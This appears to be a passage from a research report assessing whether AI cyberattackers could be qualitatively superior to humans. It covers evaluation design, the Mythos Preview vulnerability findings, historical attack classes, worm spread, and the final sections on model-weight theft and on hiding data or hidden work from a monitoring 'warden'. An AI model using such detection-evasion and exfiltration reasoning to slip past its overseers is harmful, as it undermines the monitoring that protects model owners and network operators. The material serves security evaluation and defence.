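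Testers can give the system and the people it is compared with the same information about the target, but they should share only what the system had at the start. If the system mapped Calder's network itself, the mapping was part of the task, and people who receive the finished map start with some of that task already done.

General knowledge is harder to match because nobody has time to absorb it. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 300,000 public vulnerability records from a single decade. Reading them at one a minute would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Testers can instead give people a good search tool and specialists to consult, though this also adds labour. If those people then catch up with the system, its lead didn't come from superior ability. If they still fall behind, they may lack ability,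 or the knowledge may be useful only when a single person or system holds all of it.

Taking information away from the system is cheaper, since it requires no people, but it answers a different question. Suppose a system breaks into 60% of a set of targets when it has their source code and 15% when it doesn't. It clearly depends on the source code, but people might depend on it just as much. Here are two invented results for human teams:

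| | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 15% | 60% |
| Human teams, first possibility | 12% | 56% |
| Human teams, second possibility | 12% | 18% |

A test that gave the source code only to the system would show a fivefold lead in both cases, 60% against 12%. In the first case, nearly all of that lead came from the source code. In the second, most of the lead remains when people have the code too, so the system makes much better use of the same information.

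### A search that one address can end

Operating systems place the parts of a program at random positions in memory, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Suppose the layout stays fixed and has 28 bits of randomness, which makes 2^28, or about 268 million, equally likely positions. An attacker who tries them one by one will have to try half of them on average, or about 134 million. At one try a second, that takes over four years.

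Skill can't improve the guesses, because all positions are equally likely. Speed helps if the target allows it. At a thousand tries a second, the average of 134 million tries would take 37 hours. But wrong guesses often crash the program, and the firm that watches Calder's logs would probably notice the crashes.

If the whole program has shifted by one random amount, an attacker who learns one address can work out where everything else is and no longer needs to search. Partial information also helps, because each bit the attacker learns halves the average number of tries. Learning ten bits reduces that average to about 131,000, which would take a day and a half at one try per second.

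How the attacker got the address determines what the success shows. If somebody supplied it, the attacker was only better informed. If the attacker got it by finding a second vulnerability that reveals addresses, that took skill, and human participants in a matched comparison should have to find it themselves. The source of such information isn't always known, as with the undocumented hardware feature in Operation Triangulation.

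### How long a secret flaw lasts

An unpublished vulnerability is among the most valuable things an attacker can know about a target. The best figures on how long such vulnerabilities stay secret predate AI agents. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses data from a private group of researchers on more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group found the underlying flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

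In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile, and in a typical 90 days less than 1%. A group with 20 secret flaws could therefore expect to lose about one a year. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders discovered and disclosed 40% of the flaws.

These figures cover only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of stockpiling worry more about rival agencies secretly finding the same flaws. Ablon (2017), presenting the study at a security conference, acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been ideal.

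Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for the low overlap. Flaws may be so plentiful that two groups seldom find the same one, or they may be very hard to find. A large stockpile is better evidence of skill if flaws are hard to find, because if they are plentiful it mostly shows that somebody spent a long time looking. In either case, an attacker who inherits the stockpile gets the advantage without needing the skill to find the flaws.

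The group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw. About 31% of the exploits took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and one took 955 days. In a matched comparison, a team given the flaw but only two days to exploit it would therefore often run out of time.

AI has since made old flaws much easier to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, both heavily checked projects. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that severe flaws at least a decade old turned up several times more often than before. Their work hasn't yet been peer reviewed, but it draws on public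 records rather than AI companies' claims.

A simplified version of the model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) shows what this could do to a stockpile. Let U be the number of unknown flaws, η the number that new code adds each year, λ the yearly rate at which people find the unknown ones, and k the factor by which AI speeds this up. Then

change in U per year = η − kλU,

and U settles at η/(kλ). If discovery becomes ten times as fast, the number of unknown flaws eventually falls to a tenth, but it never reaches zero while programmers keep adding new ones.

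If we apply the same speed-up to RAND's 5.7%, a stockpile would lose about 11% of its flaws a year with discovery twice as fast and about 44% with discovery ten times as fast. These are rough illustrations that assume AI finds every flaw equally easily, but an agency may hold mostly flaws that AI misses. The agency could also use AI to refill its stockpile. If stockpiled flaws do become known sooner, an attacker's lead will depend less on its stockpile and more on its ability to keep finding new flaws.

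It is less clear whether attackers now use published flaws faster. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable shift so far in the time from disclosure to attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), using the public Zero Day Clock dataset, reports that the median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. If that dataset groups flaws by year of disclosure, part of the fall is an artifact of the grouping, because a flaw disclosed in January 2026 couldn't have a 771-day delay by July of that year. *Certifying Ghosts* attributes the fall to causes other than AI.

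### Tests that give away part of the answer

Many tests of AI systems supply information that a real attacker would have to find. In an early experiment by Fang and colleagues, which *xOffense* (2025) recounts, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when it had their public descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. The model is now very old, but the 87% score would still mean little to a reader who didn't know what the testers had told it.

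Current tests give the agent different amounts of information. The main task in *CyberGym* (2025) provides the source code and a written description of the flaw, and other difficulty levels range from open-ended searching to tasks that include details of the patch. *ExploitGym* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2026) provides an input that already triggers the flaw, to measure whether the agent can turn a flaw into an attack. OpenAI runs 34 of the web attacks in CVE-Bench without giving its models a description or the source code, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

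A high score on *ExploitGym* therefore doesn't show that a system could have found the flaw, and a low score on CVE-Bench doesn't show which part of the job the system failed at. Testing agents on the same targets with different amounts of information can separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) does this for websites. Most agents improved substantially once they knew which web addresses were vulnerable, so finding the right place was much of their difficulty. *AgentXploit* (2026) has one mode that supplies the flaw, to test exploit-building alone, and others that hide it. Both papers compare informed AI agents with uninformed ones. To find out whether information explains a lead over people, testers would need to give people the same hints.

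General knowledge can also leak into a test through a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had published. But its training data may still include thousands of descriptions of similar flaws. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on its browser and judged it as good as elite security researchers, but said the model had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. This is consistent with very broad knowledge of familiar kinds of flaw.

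### Recognising a flaw and finding one

A dispute about Mythos Preview was about how much of the answer testers had given the model. Anthropic's researchers gave it a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and started separate copies on different files. Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings in addition to the 27-year-old flaw.

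Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the AI security company AISLE was already revising its reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort, who founded AISLE, had given eight small, cheap models the function that contained one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight spotted it, but only one of eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits from that conclusion.

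Somebody had already picked out the right function for the models, and the OpenBSD prompt also pointed to the kind of arithmetic involved. Fort acknowledged that this made the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He also tested six models on the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. A model that labels all code vulnerable would flag every real flaw but wouldn't help anyone find one. FreeBSD's core has roughly 35,000 files, so false alarms on even 1% of them would give reviewers 350 files to check.

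Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) varied the help more systematically. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, ran five models eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the flawed function alone. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 ranked the right function first and explained part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs, and no other model did so. With only the function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 explained it every time. No model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw when given the whole file, and none did so in more than two of eight runs when given only the function. Even the whole-file runs gave the models some help, because somebody had already chosen the file.

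Other results are more favourable to AISLE. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. For *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner and gave six models the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised one false alarm about it in 18 runs on the repaired version. Fort also scanned FreeBSD's entire core with a cheap model, which left hundreds of candidates. Reviewing the top 30 to 40 more closely revealed several real bugs, some of which the maintainers confirmed.

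That answers the objection that cheap models work only on hand-picked passages. But Fort's team designed the scanner after learning about the flaw they would test it on, and its prompts also supplied information by including people's knowledge of common kinds of flaw. *System Over Model* also doesn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, as a penetration tester points out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

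So the FreeBSD flaw is weak evidence of unusual insight, because much weaker models can find it when pointed to the right place, and skilled people probably could have too. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos* was more surprised that human researchers had missed such flaws than that AI had found them. The OpenBSD flaw is better evidence, since several models failed to explain it even when given the function. But neither side gave the code to human experts, and it is too late to do so now that both flaws are public.

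When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it could have tested whether the model was only better informed than human experts. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, and most were presumably unknown outside the company. Anthropic could have given two groups of trusted experts the same source code and ample time, and told only one group which files to read. If that group had found most of the flaws and the other group few, people's main difficulty would have been knowing where to look. If both groups had failed, it would have been much harder to argue that the model was only better informed.

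## What would make an attacker qualitatively superior?

Even if both groups had failed, the experts might only have needed another year. A qualitatively superior attacker succeeds where people fail even when they have ample time, ample staff and the same information. Testers have to give the human team all three at once, because each may be useless without the others. A team with the source code of Calder's login software but only two days to read it will probably fail, and so will a team with a year but no code.

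"Ample" is hard to pin down, since a team that fails can always ask for another month. One solution is to keep adding resources and see whether the team's success rate keeps rising. Suppose an AI system breaks into 60% of a set of targets, and human teams with the same information get these invented results:

| | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 12 months, twice the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 10% | 25% | 45% | 55% |
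| Second possibility | 5% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

If people are catching up with the system, it is only faster. If they have levelled off far below it, nothing suggests that a second year would help. Such a plateau is much better evidence of qualitative superiority than a failure at a single deadline, though it doesn't prove that people would never succeed.

This standard excludes much of what people call superhuman. Zhuo and colleagues describe agents that study a network they have entered, identify what is valuable there and change their methods when they meet a security measure. They call this combination of breadth and depth a "qualitative shift". But a skilled gang could always tailor an attack to Calder, so these agents make such attacks cheaper without making them qualitatively superior.

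### Signs to look for

Few organisers could afford year-long trials, so evaluators will mostly have to judge qualitative superiority from the attacks themselves. They might see a new class of attack that works even against defenders who have fixed every familiar kind of mistake, a chain of exploits that no human team could have planned, or a strategy that stays correct while the defender keeps changing theirs. The attack might also use a method that experts understand only after seeing it, or don't understand even then.

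The length of a chain is weak evidence by itself that an attacker is qualitatively superior, because a team can divide a long chain into links and give each to a specialist, as Stuxnet's makers presumably did. Dividing the work fails when the links depend on each other in ways that no specialist can see alone. Suppose a harmless-looking quirk in Calder's login software is useful to an attacker only because of another quirk in its directory server. If two specialists each know 10,000 facts about their own system, there are 100 million pairs of facts to consider, which would take them about 14 working years together at one pair a second. Adding a third specialist who knows 10,000 facts about another system would raise the number of combinations to a trillion.

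Specialists in two fields find many good combinations of facts by discussing what looks promising, but they would miss those that look unpromising to both. A system that knew both fields might notice them, but its advantage might come from knowing more than either specialist. Testers could check by telling a human team which two facts matter. If the team then builds the attack easily, the system's advantage was in noticing the connection.

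### Three discoveries people made

New classes of attack have a history, which gives some idea of how novel human work can be.

An attacker who corrupts a program's memory usually wants the program to run instructions of the attacker's choosing. The simplest way is to write those instructions into memory, but defenders blocked this by ensuring that no part of memory was both writable and executable. From 1997, attackers responded by making a program call functions it already contained. Defenders considered this attack much weaker, since it could only call one function after another, and removing the dangerous functions would weaken it further.

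*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that both beliefs were wrong. Its technique, *return-oriented programming*, strings together fragments of existing code, each two or three instructions long, and can carry out any computation without calling a function. Many of these fragments are unintended. Instructions for common processors vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts reading in the middle of one can find different instructions. *Return-Oriented Programming* (Buchanan, Roemer and Savage, 2008) pointed out that many other security systems also relied on keeping malicious code out.

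That belief had lasted about ten years. Others before Shacham had already used short code fragments to connect function calls, but the closest earlier method still needed whole functions and couldn't branch.

Rowhammer overturned a more basic assumption, that reading one memory address never changes the data at another. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) found in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly activating one row makes nearby rows lose charge. As few as 139,000 accesses could change a bit. That many accesses take about seven milliseconds at the fastest rate the chips allow, and a chip restores each row's charge only every 64 milliseconds. They found errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. They left building an attack to later research, and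 Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two that worked. Mutlu and Kim suggest in *RowHammer* that this may be the first circuit-level failure to become a widespread security vulnerability.

Programmers had relied on this assumption since the first commercial memory chips, around 1970. Manufacturers knew even then that cells could disturb each other, so they tried to isolate the cells and screen out bad chips. The oldest module that failed the test dated from 2010, so attackers may have been able to exploit the assumption for only about four years. Intel was already filing patents on the problem in 2012.

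The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploit the way processors work ahead. While waiting for data from memory, a processor guesses what the program will do next and carries on, then discards the results if the guess was wrong. Designers assumed that this discarded work couldn't affect security. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and that an attacker can recover secrets from those traces by timing later reads. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) describes a related attack, in which some processors let an ordinary program's discarded work use data from the operating system's protected memory.

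This false assumption probably survived the longest. According to Hackaday (2018), a paper from the 1990s warned about data entering the cache across privilege boundaries, but nobody exploited the problem for twenty years. Most of what an exploit needed became available during that time. cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) traces Meltdown's foundations to work on cache timing from around 2005, and Kocher and colleagues also borrowed from return-oriented programming. A defence developed against a different attack turned out to stop most of Meltdown.

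Several groups then found the flaws at almost the same time. Gruber (2018) quotes a Wired report that a team from Graz, Austria, warned Intel and learned it was the fourth to report this kind of attack within months. According to Fortune (2018), Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero had found both flaws and alerted Intel first. The account on cyber.wtf explains the timing better than Kocher, who called it "a crazy coincidence". In that account, researchers all start from the same published work, so the frontier looks much the same to each of them.

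### Would a new class of attack prove anything?

People made all of these discoveries, so one new class of attack wouldn't show that a system is qualitatively superior. The system might be only a few months ahead of the fourth human team.

A high rate of discovery would be more impressive. Three discoveries between 2007 and 2018 is about one every four years, though the list is selective, so this rate is only illustrative. At that rate, the chance of five in a single year is about one in 100,000, so a system that found five wouldn't just have been lucky. But it might have done twenty years of human work, which would make it a faster attacker, not necessarily a qualitatively superior one. Discoveries per hour of work would be more informative, but nobody knows how many hours people spent looking for flaws like Spectre, including in searches that found nothing.

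The depth of an attacker's discoveries would be better evidence of qualitative superiority than their rate. A discovery is deep if the assumption it overturns had been false for a long time while capable people had good reason to test it. Rowhammer's forty years count for less than Spectre's twenty because people had less reason to test the assumption that Rowhammer overturned. Evaluators could also measure depth by keeping a system's discovery secret, telling human teams only which component is at fault, and seeing how long they take to find the flaw. Human teams would have needed only months to find Spectre and Meltdown, even without the hint. If strong teams still had nothing after several years, it would be hard to argue that the system had merely found the flaw a little sooner than people would have.

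Discovering a new class of flaw would still leave some doubt about whether an attacker was qualitatively superior, because people can also be far ahead of their field. IBM's cipher designers kept a lead of more than fifteen years in differential cryptanalysis. Failing to discover a new class wouldn't settle the question either. Mozilla said that Claude Mythos Preview had found none, but a system might still be able to combine familiar flaws in ways no team could plan.

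### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. The stone proved useful much later in the game, which AlphaGo won. Professionals have since studied such moves and adopted some of them.

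Two games later, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a similarly low probability, and he won the game. So a surprising move doesn't show that the player is superior. The evidence that AlphaGo was superior was its four wins out of five, and the 60 online games in a row that a later version won against leading professionals.

Most experts understood return-oriented programming and Spectre only after someone had explained them, so the fact that experts understood an attack only afterwards doesn't distinguish it from the best human work. Whether people can extend the method once it has been explained is more informative. Researchers did this with Meltdown and Spectre, developing many related attacks. If people can do the same with a system's method, it has become ordinary human knowledge and the system found it first. If they can confirm that the method works but can't adapt it to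 the next version of the software, the case for a difference in quality is much stronger.

Testers would have to rule out that a method is hard to understand only because it is untidy. The 70,000 drawing commands in NSO's iPhone exploit would baffle anyone who didn't know the plan, but the plan fits in a paragraph. Before concluding that people can't understand a method, testers should find the simplest version that works and see whether people understand that.

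### Does enough speed become quality?

Bostrom's 2014 book separates speed, collective and quality superintelligence, but argues that they have the same *indirect reach*, meaning that any one of them could eventually create the others. An attacker that was only faster than humans could spend a month, which might be centuries of human thought, inventing better methods or designing a better attacker, and so move from the speed category to the quality category.

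Given two hundred years, the human team attacking Calder could also build an AI system of its own. If that counted, no attacker would ever be qualitatively superior. The comparison is useful only if it is limited to *direct reach*, meaning what each side can do without first building something smarter than itself. This fits the baseline of people with ordinary tools and no AI agents. Bostrom thinks that quality superintelligence could directly solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of speed or collective superintelligence.

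The physicist David Deutsch denies that there is any such difference in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand, just as any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. People may be slow and forgetful, but notebooks and computers can make up for that. If he is right, one attacker can be superior to another only in speed and memory.

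The history of attacks gives his view some support, since people came to understand every discovery described above. But understanding an attack is much easier than finding it, and the time needed to find one can grow exponentially.

Suppose an attack on Calder needs eight steps, each with 30 plausible options, and the attacker learns nothing until all eight are right. If trying one combination takes a minute, the time to try them all depends mainly on how many options the attacker can dismiss at a glance:

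| Options left at each step | Combinations | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 656 billion | 1.2 million years |
| 10 | 100 million | 190 years |
| 3 | 6,561 | 4.6 days |

An attacker with no judgement who worked a thousand times as fast would still need more than 1,200 years, while one with good judgement working at ordinary speed would finish in under a week. The thousandfold speed-up would allow only two more steps in the original time. So a system that finds such a chain quickly must have skipped most of the unpromising options, and the judgement to do that is a large part of what "quality" means.

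In many real attacks, though, the attacker can check each step before starting the next. With 30 options at each of eight steps, finding the right sequence then takes at most 240 attempts, or four hours at one attempt a minute. The exponential argument applies only when partial success gives no signal, or when a few failures would alert the defenders.

Some work also can't be divided. If an idea depends on 300 interacting details, one mind has to bring them together. Deutsch would say that a notebook solves this, and perhaps it does, but a person still has to read the notes one at a time, and adding a thousand people with notebooks doesn't give any one of them more memory. The target also changes while people work, so if Calder replaces its login software every five years, an attack on that software that takes fifty years to work out will be obsolete before anyone can use it.

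Deutsch could be right in principle, and it might still matter little to defenders. A claim that an attacker is qualitatively superior needs to specify a budget, such as "beyond a thousand people working for ten years", because evidence could support or undermine that but not "beyond people for ever". The claim can also stop being true. If a system's judgement about where to look turns out to be a rule it can teach, people will learn the rule, and the system will then be at most better informed. Human players learned some of AlphaGo's moves in this way.

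### Can game theory supply superhuman strategy?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make the most explicit claim of qualitative superiority. They say that the game-theoretic advice in Alias Robotics' latest system lets AI agents reason better than humans.

For example, suppose an attacker can reach Calder's designs through either the directory server or the backup server, and one analyst can watch only one server at a time. The analyst catches 90% of attacks on the directory server when watching it, 60% of attacks on the backup server when watching it, and none on the unwatched server. The analyst should watch the directory server 40% of the time and the backup server 60%. The attacker then succeeds 64% of the time by either route. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. If the analyst split the time equally instead, an attacker who noticed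 could choose the backup server and succeed 70% of the time.

The Alias Robotics system does this with larger maps and gives the agent a short summary of the result. A language model draws the maps from the log of an attack in progress. The equilibrium is only correct for the routes on the map, so the advice may be precise but useless if the map leaves out a telephone call to the help desk. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, the layer "does not invent new attacks".

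The reported rise in success from 20.0% to 42.9% also isn't a comparison of advice with no advice. There were three groups:

| Form of advice | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Summary from a fixed template | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| Summary written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% |

The rise shows the effect of rewording the advice. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large favouring the new wording would still occur about 18% of the time. For the comparison with no advice, the figure is about 9%. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 43% from a true rate of 20% would take about 60 attempts in each group. All 44 attempts also attacked the same practice target through Shellshock, a famous flaw from 2014.

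The contests between attackers and defenders test the claim more directly because the opponent can respond. The two-to-one result comes from one of two "very easy" challenges. On that challenge, a team whose attacker and defender shared the advice won 52.4% of its matches against an unadvised team and lost 28.6%. Those percentages are consistent with 11 wins and 6 losses, a lead that equal teams would produce by chance about one time in six. On the other challenge, the same kind of team won 38.1% and lost 33.3%.

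When only the attacker received advice, its team lost more matches than it won on both challenges. The margins were small, but this system was supposed to excel at choosing the right strategy against an adapting defender. *Cybersecurity AI* suggests that the advised attackers became fixated on routes that had stopped working. That is a failure of strategy, and a skilled human attacker would probably soon abandon a closed route.

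The research compares the models directly with people only once, on a task where human experts drew their own maps of five attacks. The language models drew theirs in under a minute, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes, and the models' maps included 70% to 90% of the key points that the experts had found. *Cybersecurity AI* concludes that human expertise "remains unmatched" at capturing subtle and indirect attacks. The models were therefore faster but produced lower-quality maps, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of reasoning that exceeds humans. There is also little independent evidence. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) noted a shortage of systematic research on how well game-playing language models suit security problems.

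A claim of qualitative superiority would require comparing the AI system with elite human attackers, against the same human defenders and on targets that require real planning. *Cybersecurity AI* mentions exercises against the best human teams as possible future work. Half of the human attackers should receive the same calculated advice as the system. If they match the system, its advantage came from a calculation that anyone can run on a computer in less than five milliseconds. Each side should also have unlimited time for each move, so that speed can't decide the contest.

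In games small enough to solve, testers could also measure how much each player's strategy would concede to a perfect opponent. The analyst who divides the time equally concedes six percentage points. If a system conceded almost nothing across many such games, while experts with unlimited time and the same map kept conceding five or ten points, that would be good evidence of better strategy, at least in games where all the moves are listed in advance.

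## What limits do physics and networks set?

Even an attacker with a perfect strategy has to work through cables, machines and people, which can handle only so much data and take time to respond. These limits apply to human and AI attackers alike, so they cap how far an AI system could outperform humans. No attacker can exceed such a limit, but a more intelligent one may find a plan that avoids it.

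### Waiting for replies

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If 16,000 km of cable separate an attacker from Calder Pumps, each command takes at least 80 milliseconds (ms) to arrive, and the reply takes just as long. A thousand exchanges in which each command depends on the previous reply therefore take at least 160 seconds.

A human attacker would hardly notice network delay. Someone who thinks for 30 seconds before each of 1,000 commands spends over eight hours thinking and only 160 seconds waiting for the network. A system that thinks a thousand times as fast spends 30 seconds thinking and the same 160 seconds waiting, so it finishes about 159 times as fast as the person. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking would raise that only to about 190 times.

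A better cable wouldn't help much, since a signal at light's full speed would still need 107 seconds for the thousand exchanges. But the attacker can rent a server 100 km from Calder, where the exchanges take about one second if the decisions are also made there. If the AI model runs on the other side of the world, the server saves time only on decisions simple enough for an ordinary program. Intelligence can also reduce the number of exchanges, because the attacker can plan further ahead and send instructions that cover the likely replies. If each message replaces ten, the remaining 100 exchanges take 16 seconds over the original distance.

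### How fast a worm can spread

The Slammer worm, which began spreading on 25 January 2003, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch already existed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 computers, and that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first.

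A rough calculation shows where that figure comes from. Slammer sent copies of itself to random addresses. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, so about one copy in 57,000 would reach a vulnerable machine. Early on, each infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second and so found a new victim about every 14 seconds. That implies a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured one.

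The number of guesses per second depended on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry each second. An earlier worm, Code Red, waited for a response from each address, so network delay slowed it and its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. Slammer didn't wait, so it could send copies as fast as connections allowed. After about three minutes, it was making 55 million guesses a second across the internet, and its copies were clogging networks. If Slammer had reached all 75,000 machines by then, each averaged only about 730 guesses a second, less than a fifth of the early rate.

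An attacker who already had a list of vulnerable machines wouldn't need to search for them. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated such an attack, which nobody had reported in the wild. In the fastest simulation, the worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 ms. The paper estimated 1.3 seconds for services that require the infected machine and its target to set up a connection first.

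Bandwidth and delay together set this limit. Even over the very fast connection that Staniford and colleagues assumed for the starting machine, sending a million copies of a worm the size of Slammer would take over four seconds. Other machines can share the work, but most copies then need two successive crossings of the internet. Each crossing took 103 ms on average, so delay alone accounts for about 206 ms of the 510 ms.

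Better planning can still make a worm spread faster. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, showed that scheduling the messages more carefully made the spread nearly twice as fast for a million machines, and five times as fast in a test with 2,500. The half-second figure itself replaced an earlier estimate of 30 seconds by the same researchers, who later wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated". The earlier estimate was the limit of one particular plan, and a better plan was about 60 times as fast. But little room for further improvement remains. Even with unlimited bandwidth, a copy has to cross the network once, so with the network delays of 2004, no plan could be more than roughly five times as fast as the half-second one.

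This extra speed would help an attacker very little against defenders who respond by hand. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer's author did not show superhuman skill, and made two mistakes in the code that chose the random addresses. Most of the improvement from ten minutes to half a second comes from the attacker being better informed, because it has the list.

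### How much data has to move

Suppose a thief wants to steal an AI model that takes up 5 terabytes, or 5 trillion bytes. Moving it in two months takes a steady 7.6 million bits per second (Mbit/s), about as much as streaming a high-definition film. If the owner restricts all outgoing traffic to 1 Mbit/s, the theft takes at least 15 months. Dean thinks the main challenge in protecting models against criminal gangs and insiders is restricting the fast connections out of data centres.

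Such a restriction is useless for protecting ideas. Dean compares stealing a model at 2 TB a month with stealing 1 kilobyte (KB) of a company's most important research secrets, about 170 words, which an employee could memorise. He says the volumes differ by a factor of about a million, but his figures give two billion.

Intelligence helps only a little with reducing the amount of data to move. No compression method can shrink a file below the information it contains, but a thief might accept a less accurate copy. Storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce 5 TB to 1.25 TB. A thief with enough computers might do better to steal the research secrets and train a similar model. The thief could also avoid the network by carrying a 5 TB drive out of the building. If that took an hour, the data would move about 1,500 times as fast as the two-month theft requires.

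### How much an attacker can hide

Sending 7.6 Mbit/s out of a company for two months might attract attention. Information theorists have worked out, for simplified settings, how much a sender can transmit with almost no risk of detection. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender whose signal reaches both a receiver and a "warden" watching for hidden messages, with random noise affecting what each receives. If the sender has n opportunities to transmit a symbol, called *channel uses*, the number of bits that can be hidden grows only with √n. Under this *square-root law*, hiding twice as many bits takes four times as many channel uses.

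Coin tosses show why. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so a cheat could add a few extra heads without arousing suspicion. In a million tosses, the typical difference is about 500, so the cheat can hide only ten times as many extra heads in a hundred times as many tosses. *Hiding Information in Noise*, a 2015 review by Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, gives the same explanation for the law, that the total noise grows with n but its random variation, in which the signal has to hide, grows only with √n.

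The 2012 paper also proves that no code can do better under its assumptions. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, eventually either the warden detects the sender or the receiver can't read the message reliably. To detect the sender, the warden needs only to measure the total power of the signal.

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give a formula for the number of bits when the warden has all the other information it could obtain:

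bits = (warden's noise ÷ receiver's noise) × √(δn) ÷ ln 2.

Here δ measures how much evidence the sender is willing to give the warden. Suppose the noise is equal and δ is 0.02. The warden's rates of false alarms and missed messages then add up to at least 0.9, where pure guessing would give 1, and the sender can hide about 0.204√n bits. With a billion channel uses per second, the law gives these times:

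| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 7.6 Mbit/s, without hiding | Time when hidden in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research secrets | 1 KB | 1 ms | 1.5 seconds |
| A long document | 1 MB | 1 second | 18 days |
| Calder's pump designs (invented size) | 20 GB | 6 hours | 20 million years |
| A large AI model | 5 TB | 2 months | 1.2 trillion years |

Hiding a thousand times as much data takes a million times as long, so perfect secrecy is easy for a paragraph but practically impossible for a large file.

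Similar laws apply to computer networks, which send data in small units called packets. In *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (2016), Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues assumed that ordinary packets leave at random moments and that the warden sees only their timing. Under their formula, with the same standard of 0.9, a sender can add about 1,400 packets to 100 million, or about 2 MB at 1,400 bytes per packet. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) extends the law to traffic with other patterns of random gaps.

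The law also covers hidden work on a server. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (Anumula, Yardi and Ravi, 2026) studies a server operator who secretly runs jobs for someone else while the legitimate customer monitors how many jobs the server completes in each busy period. If the customer's jobs keep the server busy half the time, the result implies that the operator could hide about 490 extra jobs among two million at the same level of risk. This would severely limit an intruder who wanted to run heavy calculations on a victim's computers, if the victim monitored them this well.

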